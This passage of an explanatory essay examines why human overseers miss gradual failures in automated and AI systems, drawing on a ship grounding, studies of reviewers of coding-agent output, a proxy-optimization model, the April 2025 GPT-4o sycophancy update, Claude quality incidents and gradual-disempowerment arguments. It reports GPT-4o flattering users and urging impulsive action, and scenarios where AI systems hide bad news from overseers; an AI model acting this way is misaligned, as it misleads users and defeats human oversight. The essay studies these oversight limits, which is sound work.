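The drift was probably impossible to perceive. A ship moving sideways at half a mile an hour in the open ocean passes nothing that would reveal the drift, much as a person in a virtual-reality headset cannot feel that she is walking in a circle. The brief chirp and the small letters were also weak signals, and the sun's glare hid the buoy.

The later cues were strong and the lookouts saw them, but the second officer misinterpreted their reports. He believed a detailed map that showed the ship on course, so each unexpected sight seemed to need another explanation. He resembled the drivers who looked at the obstacle but did not brake.

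Tiredness at the end of a watch cannot explain the accident. Three officers rotated through four-hour watches, and the error lasted through nine watches. Each officer arrived fresh, with "DR" on the screen. The NTSB ruled out fatigue. The second officer had slept for about seven hours after his previous watch and napped for two before his last one.

Several failures came from design. The alarm compared two estimates that could go wrong in the same way. The receiver had a switch for an external alarm, but nobody had connected one. Earlier GPS faults had usually set off the position alarm and made the map jump, so the crew had come to rely on the alarm and had stopped checking the receiver. The NTSB describes this as an inversion of the primary indicator and its backup.

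The captain required officers to plot the ship's position by hand every hour, but they plotted the GPS coordinates, so the chart would agree with the map even if both were wrong. The second officer had three weeks of training on board, with no formal course or exam on the automated bridge. He also reduced the radar's range from 12 miles to 6, so he did not see Nantucket. The island was less than 10 miles away when the captain finally switched on a second radar at the longer range.

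The NTSB listed both the officers' overreliance on automation and the system's poor design among the probable causes. Its account of what the officers believed relies on their testimony after the accident, and one grounding is not enough to establish how often crews catch such faults. The technical record is much more reliable, and it supports the simple remedy of comparing the GPS position with one from an independent source. Near Bermuda, the GPS and Loran-C positions normally differed by half a mile to a mile, and at the average rate of drift the error would have exceeded a mile after about two hours.

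An editor could make the same mistake by asking the writing tool to grade its own rewrites. If an update changed both how the tool writes and what it grades as clear, the grades could stay high even as the rewrites became less clear.

### Reviewing the work of AI agents

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to plan a task, act on files or other software, observe the result and repeat. People who delegate programming to an agent review code that they did not write and often did not watch being written.

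In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular users of AI, who said they checked its work less closely when the stakes were low, time was short or the system had done well before. Some did this deliberately, while others realized it only afterwards, such as one who discovered that the AI had cited an article that did not exist.

The team then asked 36 people to complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others it had a defect that made the automatic tests fail, and in the remaining two it had a silent defect that the tests did not reveal. In a billing task, for example, the code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Participants could expose this by entering a charge and an equal refund, which should leave a balance of zero. The researchers had warned them that the tests covered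 only basic functions.

| What participants did | Silent-defect tasks, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the required tests | 65 |
| Checked a risk related to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognized the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Two more people fixed the defect by other routes, bringing the total to 28 of 71, or 39%. Most people checked the code, but often in ways that could not have revealed the defect. Some asked the agent itself to handle unusual cases or write the tests. In five cases, people had the evidence but did not understand what it meant.

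Participants' confidence was a poor indicator of whether they had found the defect. When they missed it and rated their confidence, they gave a 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of cases. The detection rate rose from 28% in the first three tasks to 51% in the last three, after participants had seen how their first solutions performed. Their confidence hardly changed. The improvement may have come from this feedback or from practice.

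A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects when the previous task had failed its tests, and 1 of 11 when a correct task came between the failure and the defect. Only six people contributed to the second figure, so Dissanayake and colleagues treat the effect as suggestive. People caught about the same share of silent defects before their first visible failure as after it (39% and 40%).

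The agent's first version was wrong in four of the six tasks, so this experiment did not test automation that seldom fails. Participants missed 61% of silent defects even when the agent failed this often, and they might miss more after months of correct code. But they described the tasks as low-stakes, and they might check code for a bank more carefully. The results also depended heavily on the defect, since participants fixed 75% of the defects in the billing task but only 8% in another.

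Many coding agents also ask for permission before they run a command or change a file. Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of its agent Claude Code approve 93% of these prompts. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve, but a high approval rate does not prove it. Users could have refused exactly the 7% of requests that were harmful, or they could have refused 7% at random and let through 93% of the harmful ones. Telling these cases apart requires knowing which requests were harmful.

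A careful reviewer could often find evidence of an error before a task fails. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, examined the records of 95 tasks that groups of AI agents had failed. In 72% of them, the record contained evidence against the error before the task failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. A language model annotated the records. Because the sample contained only failures, the study does not show how often a reviewer looking for such evidence would raise false alarms about successful tasks.

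### Proposals for keeping reviewers engaged

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, a position paper, reviews earlier research and proposes ways to support reviewers, but does not test them. One proposal is to track whether people spend less time on each review while their approval rate stays the same. Others are to plant known errors in an agent's output, give reviewers who miss them a break or more training, and divide long tasks into shifts. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest that people record their own judgment before they see the agent's answer and regularly do the work without AI.

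The evidence for these ideas is uneven. Research on visual search supports planting targets, though mainly for detecting targets that resemble the planted ones. The experiments on controllers and monitors support regular practice at the task itself. Shifts can reduce fatigue, but they did not help the *Royal Majesty*, where each new officer relied on the same faulty position. A relief reviewer also needs a separate source of information.

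Review time is hard to interpret. In the Python experiment, people spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. But the longer time includes repairing the code, so the difference does not show that five more minutes of reading would have revealed the defect. An experienced reviewer may also speed up because she has learned where to look. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that tracking reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may start working to satisfy the measure.

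### When light checking is rational

Calling someone complacent for trusting a reliable system may seem unfair, because checking takes time and a person who checked everything an agent did would gain little by delegating the work. Users made this argument in the interviews.

The argument fits the flight simulation less well. If the people with the constant system had neglected the meters to do better elsewhere, they should have tracked better than the other group. Parasuraman and colleagues found no significant difference. But participants lost nothing of value when they missed a malfunction, so the experiment provides little evidence about how they would weigh a real loss.

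A short calculation shows when light checking makes sense. Let p be the share of rewrites that are faulty, h the share of faults that a careful check catches, L the cost of a fault that reaches readers, and c the cost of a check. A check is worthwhile if:

p × h × L > c

Suppose a check costs $1 of the editor's time and catches 80% of faults, and each fault that gets through costs $40.

| Faulty rewrites | Average loss that one check prevents | Cost of the check | Cheaper choice |
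|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $0.64 | $1 | Skip it |
| 10% | $3.20 | $1 | Check |

Checking and not checking cost the same when about 3.1% of rewrites are faulty. At 2%, the editor is right not to check, and she saves $360 per week on 1,000 rewrites.

Now suppose an update raises the share of faulty rewrites to 10%. Skipping the checks then costs her $2,200 a week more than doing them, but it seems as sensible as before because she still believes the share is 2%, an estimate that came from checks she no longer makes. The faults reach readers, and unless they complain, she learns nothing that would change her mind. The ship's officers were in a similar position. The GPS had worked well for more than three years, but its antenna had since become detached, so that record was no longer a guide to its reliability.

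The editor can keep most of the savings by checking only a small random sample. Checking fifty rewrites a week costs $50. She would find an average of 0.8 faults a week if 2% of all rewrites were faulty, and 4 if 10% were. If she investigates whenever she finds at least three, she has about a 5% chance of a false alarm in a week when the rate is still 2%, and a 77% chance of noticing a rise to 10% in its first week. To detect a slower rise, she could plot the weekly counts on a control chart.

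The sample has to be random, because the cases a tool flags as doubtful may exclude the faults it misses. The calculation also assumes that she keeps catching 80% of the faults in the pages she checks. If months of good results make her read the sample less carefully, she will find fewer faults and may conclude that the tool has improved.

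## Whether these limits threaten oversight of optimized systems

An editor who checks fifty random rewrites a week can catch the faults she looks for, but a quality that nobody thinks to check could still decline for years. The argument that overseers would let this happen has five premises:

1. Optimizing an incomplete objective can lower qualities that the objective leaves out.
2. The loss comes in steps that are small compared with what overseers notice.
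3. Overseers compare the system with a recent state of it.
4. No instrument records the quality.
5. Nobody corrects the system until someone notices the loss.

If all five premises are true, the loss may grow large before anyone corrects it. The premises depend on one another. For example, small steps are much less dangerous if the third premise is false, because an overseer with a fixed reference would notice even a very slow decline once it passed her threshold.

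### A model of an incomplete objective

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) supports the first premise with a mathematical model. In the model, a person uses a robot to improve the state of the world, which has L attributes that she cares about. Her utility rises with each attribute, but the attributes compete for shared resources, so she cannot maximize them all. She gives the robot a proxy, an objective that depends on only some of the attributes. The robot then keeps raising the proxy as far as the resources allow.

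Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. They include only the first two in the proxy, because well-being in particular is very hard to measure. Total utility rises at first, levels off and then falls. The same happens whichever two attributes the designers choose.

For a smaller version, suppose the writing tool has two attributes, speed and clarity, whose squares add up to at most 100. Utility is speed plus clarity, but the engineers optimize only speed.

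| Speed | Highest possible clarity | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9.8 | 11.8 |
| 5 | 8.7 | 13.7 |
| 7.07 | 7.07 | 14.1 |
| 9 | 4.4 | 13.4 |
| 9.8 | 2.0 | 11.8 |
| 10 | 0 | 10.0 |

The first gains in speed outweigh the loss of clarity, so someone who reviews the project early will see real improvement. Once speed passes 7.07, every further increase makes the project worse overall.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the optimization settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum, because otherwise the robot could take resources from that attribute to raise the proxy further. They also prove that utility eventually falls below any given level under two conditions: pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall very low. Under these conditions, no proxy that omits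 an attribute is safe to optimize forever, whatever method the robot uses. In the writing tool example, the loss is limited because speed cannot exceed 10, and utility is still 10 at that point.

The first premise requires only that such a loss can happen, and the model shows that it can. Real engineers may stop long before the limit, or find an improvement that makes the tool both faster and clearer. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) groups the model with other work on limiting how hard a system optimizes.

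The model does not support the second premise, because nothing in it makes the steps small. In the table, the steps would probably grow. Clarity falls by about 0.3 points when speed rises from 2 to 3, and by 4.4 when speed rises from 9 to 10. If every update added the same amount of speed, the later losses would be much easier to notice. They would stay small only if the gains in speed shrank, as they might once the engineers had used up the easy improvements.

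### What the remedy requires people to know

One remedy is to let the person replace the proxy at regular intervals or switch the robot off. This fails if the robot might greatly reduce an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in the proxy, because the person would then have to switch it off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an efficient robot, which reduces omitted attributes only to free resources for the ones in the proxy.

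At each interval, the person should choose the attributes with the highest sensitivity, meaning the utility gained from a small increase in an attribute divided by the resources it uses:

sensitivity of attribute i = (∂U/∂s_i) / (∂C/∂s_i)

U is utility, s_i is the level of the attribute and C is the use of resources. For the writing tool, the sensitivity is one divided by twice the attribute's current level. When speed is 2 and clarity is 9.8, the sensitivities are 0.25 and 0.05, so the engineers should work on speed. The sensitivities are equal when both attributes are at 7.07, and the engineers should stop there. If speed has gone past that point, they should switch to clarity. Updating the proxy this way guarantees improvement as long as the robot changes the world slowly enough between updates.

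The person must be able to see the state of the world, including the attributes that the proxy omits, and must know which attributes currently matter most. Both are hard if her standard shifts. An editor whose idea of normal clarity had fallen along with the clarity of the tool's output would underestimate the loss and keep asking for speed. In the model, slow change is always safer because it gives the person time to react, but a real overseer may miss a change because it is slow. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell leave limits on human rationality to future work.

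Even a crude fixed reference would help the editor a great deal. If she noticed nothing until clarity had fallen 60% from its starting level of 9.8, she would stop the engineers with clarity at 3.9, speed at 9.2 and utility at 13.1, still above the initial utility of 11.8. If she never noticed, utility would end at 10.

Another remedy is to make the robot leave every omitted attribute unchanged, so that nobody has to notice a decline. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that this is difficult, because the robot would have to protect a large and unknown set of attributes.

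### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

AI companies often update products that people are already using, so their mistakes offer a partial test of the second premise. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version was sycophantic, or overly agreeable. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

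OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. One change rewarded the model during training for answers like those users had given a thumbs-up, and such ratings can favor agreeable answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main training signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. In its first statement, quoted in Willison's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". This account fits the first premise well.

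Before release, most of OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but the release process did not include a test for it. Some expert testers said the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

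Staff then watched usage and feedback for two days. By Sunday, April 27, they could see that the model was not behaving as intended. They changed its standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

The testers' remarks complicate the fifth premise, because the testers had noticed a problem and OpenAI still didn't correct it. In signal detection terms, they supplied some evidence, but OpenAI's criterion for delaying a release was too strict for that evidence to meet.

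### Faults in Claude in 2025 and 2026

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes faults in the systems that run its Claude models. On August 5, an error began sending about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong type of server. A routine adjustment on August 29 made this much more common, and in the worst hour, on August 31, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. Two other faults began on August 25 and 26. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, and the other interfered with the selection of the next word.

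Users began to report worse answers in early August, but Anthropic had trouble telling these reports apart from the usual variation in feedback. It opened an investigation in late August, after the complaints became more frequent and persistent. Its evaluations did not detect the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Different users also had different problems, and privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. Anthropic announced on its status page on September 12 that it had identified the causes (*Model output quality*, 2025).

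Anthropic had a similar problem in 2026 with Claude Code, its programming agent. The company's report, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, traces users' complaints to three changes meant to make the product faster, cheaper or less wordy. These changes resemble the editor's situation more closely than the 2025 faults did, because each improved one quality but worsened another.

On March 4, Anthropic reduced the amount of reasoning Claude Code did by default, because long waits could make the program appear frozen. On March 26, it began deleting old reasoning from sessions that had been idle for an hour, but a bug repeated the deletion on every turn, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive. By April 14, complaints had reached the press, and Fortune (2026) warned that Anthropic could lose some of its customers' goodwill. On April 16, Anthropic added an instruction to keep replies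 short, which reduced the quality of the code.

The table counts the days until each company began to deploy a correction.

| Fault | Began | Correction | Days | What the company's tests showed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o: sycophancy | April 24, 2025 | April 28 | 4 | Good scores, and trial users liked it |
| Claude: wrong servers | August 5, 2025 | September 4 | 30 | Evaluations missed the decline |
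| Claude: stray characters | August 25, 2025 | September 2 | 8 | Evaluations missed the decline |
| Claude: choice of words | August 25–26, 2025 | September 4–12 | 9–18 | Evaluations missed the decline |
| Claude Code: less reasoning | March 4, 2026 | April 7 | 34 | Slightly worse results, much shorter waits |
| Claude Code: deleted reasoning | March 26, 2026 | April 10 | 15 | Passed code reviews and automated tests |
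| Claude Code: short replies | April 16, 2026 | April 20 | 4 | No loss in weeks of testing, then a 3% drop in a broader test |

### What sudden faults can show about drift

These cases support a weaker form of the fourth premise. Both companies had many instruments, but these usually didn't record the quality that users found lacking. The first Claude Code change was an exception, because the tests showed a small loss and the company judged it acceptable.

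The cases do not support the second premise. Each fault arrived suddenly, and users noticed within days or weeks. The server error came closest to a small step because it affected few requests at first. Anthropic took 30 days to begin correcting it and about six weeks to finish. But the error caused a large problem for a few people rather than a slight decline for everyone. Some users encountered it repeatedly because follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server.

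These examples also come from a biased sample. Companies explain declines that somebody noticed, so the examples would not include drift that went undetected. But the lack of such cases is not evidence that undetected drift is common.

The GPT-4o update suggests how gradual drift could happen. OpenAI tested its changes separately, found each one acceptable and released them together. Had it released one every few weeks, each might still have passed, and users would have had no sudden change to complain about. Restoring the previous version would then have reversed only the most recent change. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the preceding year, so sycophancy could have grown gradually, but there is no evidence that it did.

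### A standard that rises

The third premise concerns the overseer's standard. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studied how people's standards for AI answers changed on Chatbot Arena, a public website. Visitors write a request, see answers from two unnamed models, and then vote for the better one, call it a tie or say that both are bad. The study analyzed 1,260,967 votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models that had not changed.

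Voters became harder to satisfy but no worse at telling two answers apart. For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Among the fourteen pairs that appeared often in both years, the combined share rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. When voters picked a winner in 2024, they favored the stronger model about as often at the end of the year as at the start.

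The change was not due only to new visitors. Votes from the same network address became harsher by 1.90 points a month, although several people can share an address. Newcomers who arrived later were also harsher from their first recorded vote. Chen and colleagues accounted for the language, topic and difficulty of the requests, but they did not have the text, so requests may have become harder in ways they could not measure.

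Voters did not know which models they were judging, so they could not have compared each model with its own past. They seem to have used a standard formed by AI in general, which was improving quickly. An average model from August 2024 would be expected to score about 78% against one from May 2023, but the site-wide share of "both are bad" votes barely changed, from 19.4% to 20.6%.

This is evidence against the third premise when a product has competitors. If the editor's tool became vaguer while other tools became clearer, her standard would rise and the decline would be easier to see. The premise is more plausible when a product has no competitors, or when every company optimizes the same incomplete objective and all the products lose the same quality together.

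A rising standard also makes complaints less reliable, because an unchanged product will seem to get worse. Anthropic therefore had good reason to be cautious about users' early reports, even though they turned out to be right. Chen and colleagues suggest judging unchanged models during the same period as a control. When they used other unchanged models to estimate the rise in standards, the average model's apparent decline shrank from 1.40 to 0.19 points a month.

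### Experiments with worsening AI output

No published experiment seems to directly test whether people notice a gradual decline in the quality of AI output. The closest studies measure something else or use an abrupt change.

*Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (Liu, 2026) reanalyzed five public studies with 1,074 participants in total. In one of them, people solved chess problems with advice from an AI, and the quality of the advice suddenly dropped. Their performance fell sharply and then partly recovered over the remaining ten trials. This suggests that people adjust to bad advice, but Liu measured their performance, not whether they noticed the change. Someone who suspects that the advice is poor can still perform badly if they have nothing better to rely on.

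In a study of judgments about art, people who did better when the AI's advice was misleading tended to do worse when it was right. They may have been generally reluctant to take advice, just as an editor who objects to more updates can miss fewer harmful ones without being better at identifying them.

Ratings can reveal a slow decline even if no individual reports one. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Versus Human-Authored Responses in Role-Play Dialogues* (2025), people rated replies throughout long conversations. Replies written by humans improved slightly over time, while those from a language model got worse. The researchers found this by combining many ratings, so the result does not show that any one rater noticed the decline.

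Automatic measures can miss a decline. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) followed a small OpenAI model through 30 conversations of 100 turns each. As the model lost accuracy, its replies became more alike and each still made sense in context. A consistency score fell from 0.79 to 0.64, but slowly and long after the model had lost most of its accuracy. Between turns 6 and 15, the score rose. An alarm triggered by falling consistency would have missed the failure.

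A fairly simple experiment could test directly whether people miss a decline because it is gradual. Three groups would use a writing tool for several weeks. The clarity of its output would fall gradually for the first group, fall by the same total amount in one step for the second, and stay the same for the third. Each week, the researchers would ask whether the tool had changed, using the third group to count false alarms. At the end, everyone would compare unlabelled samples from the first and last weeks. If the first group could tell these samples apart but had reported fewer changes than the second, the gradual pace would have hidden the decline.

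### From light and color to prose

Until someone runs such an experiment, the second premise depends on research about light, sound, temperature and color. A skeptic can reasonably doubt that this research applies to reading. Eyes adapt to a dim room but have no similar way of adapting to vague sentences. Readers can also reread a text and check it. If a rewrite moves a meeting from Thursday to Tuesday, the editor can find the error without remembering how the tool wrote last year.

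The perception experiments therefore provide no numbers for prose, but some limits do not depend on the eyes or ears. Small steps can go unnoticed whenever people compare two noisy impressions, whatever the impressions are about. People's standards shifted both when they judged dots and when they reviewed research proposals, and radiologists missed more cancers when cancer was rare. The votes on Chatbot Arena are further evidence that standards for written answers shift too, though in that case they rose.

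How well the findings transfer probably also depends on which quality is being judged. Readers can check factual accuracy against outside sources, but they mostly have to judge tone, fairness and variety by comparison with other texts. Sycophancy is even harder to recognize in a single conversation. A user who receives praise for her business plan may simply have a good plan. To tell whether the praise is sycophantic, she would have to know how the model responds to people with bad plans.

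### Pooled complaints, old versions and visible harm

A company has far more evidence than one editor because it can combine weak signals from many users. Suppose users normally complain about 5% of answers, and a fault raises that rate by 50 percentage points for the requests it affects. If the fault affects 0.8% of requests, as Claude's server error did at first, the overall rate rises to 5.4%. The company would need about 19,000 rated answers for an 80% chance of detecting this rise, assuming it knows the normal rate exactly. If the fault affects 16% of requests, the overall rate rises to 13%, and about 65 answers are enough.

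A popular service could quickly collect 19,000 ratings, though a single user never could. The greater difficulty is that the normal rate may change even when the model does not. Chen and colleagues found that dissatisfaction with unchanged models rose by much more than 0.4 points a month.

Pooling also fails if users like the change. In the GPT-4o case, the thumbs-up ratings and the trial release both pooled users' reactions, and both favored the sycophantic version. More ratings would have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong answer. A few testers who vaguely sensed that something was off gave better evidence, because they were comparing the model with a description of how it ought to behave.

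Companies can also keep old versions of their systems so that people can compare them with new ones. This works well for software because a stored model does not deteriorate as a physical sample can. OpenAI needed its old version to undo the GPT-4o update, and the study of Chatbot Arena was possible only because some models had stayed fixed. But a company has to compare the versions on the right quality. OpenAI could have tested the new GPT-4o against the old one for sycophancy before the release, but it had no test for this.

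A final objection is that even a careless overseer will eventually notice serious harm. The officers of the *Royal Majesty*, for example, discovered their error when the ship ran aground. How much eventual discovery helps depends on how much damage is done first.

Suppose people notice a loss of clarity once it reaches 8 points, however slowly it develops. If clarity falls by 1 point a week, they notice after 8 weeks. The loss averages 4 points over that time, so readers have endured 32 point-weeks of worse prose. If clarity falls by 0.1 points a week, they notice after 80 weeks, and the total is 320 point-weeks. The slower drift does ten times as much damage even though people notice it at the same size. The objection is stronger the more easily people can undo the harm, as they can with a writing tool.

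### Claims that AI may cause harm by increments

In *What failure looks like*, Christiano (2019) applies a similar argument to society as a whole. He argues that machine learning will make people much better at achieving goals they can measure, such as reducing the number of reported crimes, but will help less with goals that are hard to measure, such as preventing crime. He expects that people will notice when the measures go wrong and improve them for a while. As the world becomes more complicated, this task will become too hard for unaided human reasoning, and people will hand it to systems that also pursue measurable goals.

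Christiano expects that there may be no particular moment when people agree that things have gone wrong. This resembles the five-premise argument, but it does not require that anyone fail to notice the change. He thinks many people will have a vague sense that something is wrong, much like OpenAI's testers, but that their attempts at reform will be poorly directed and countries that slow down will fall behind. In some of his examples, systems also hide bad news, for instance by suppressing complaints about the police, which would defeat even an overseer with no perceptual limits.

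Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, governments and culture serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need human workers, who have to be paid and kept reasonably content. If AI replaces most human work and decision-making, they argue, both kinds of influence weaken. Companies that insist on close human oversight may lose out to those that don't, and the economy could appear to thrive while people lose control of it.

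Kulveit and colleagues consider the objection that people would notice this and stop it. They reply mainly that companies can use their growing earnings from AI to influence laws and public opinion, which makes it harder for people to act on what they have noticed. The fourth premise is also only partly true here. Governments already publish labor's share of national income, which Kulveit and colleagues put at around 60% in the United States for over a century. A steady fall would be visible to anyone who kept the old numbers, although human influence over culture would be much harder to track.

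In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that such scenarios treat the public as passive. In his view, they include feedback that worsens the risks but leave out feedback that would restrain them. People interpret new technology, argue about it and organize against it. He cites the English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and the American screenwriters whose union contested the use of AI in 2023. He expects serious conflict, possibly before the most powerful systems exist, because people will react to what they believe is coming.

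This is a good reason to doubt that a society would drift quietly all the way to disaster. But Jedlička's examples mostly involve losses that people could easily perceive, such as a weaver losing his job to a machine, which is one very large change. If everyone's advice became slightly less candid, no particular group would have a reason to strike. Jedlička also notes that machine-breaking often had only a brief direct effect, and that current protests are too small to stop the spread of AI.

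Evidence of public alarm cannot settle the dispute, because Christiano and Kulveit's team both allow that people may see a problem and fail to fix it. Whether alarm leads to effective correction matters more. It did at OpenAI and Anthropic, which began each correction within 34 days. Those companies could withdraw a change or restore an earlier version of their software, but a society that came to depend on AI for most of its work would have no earlier version to restore.
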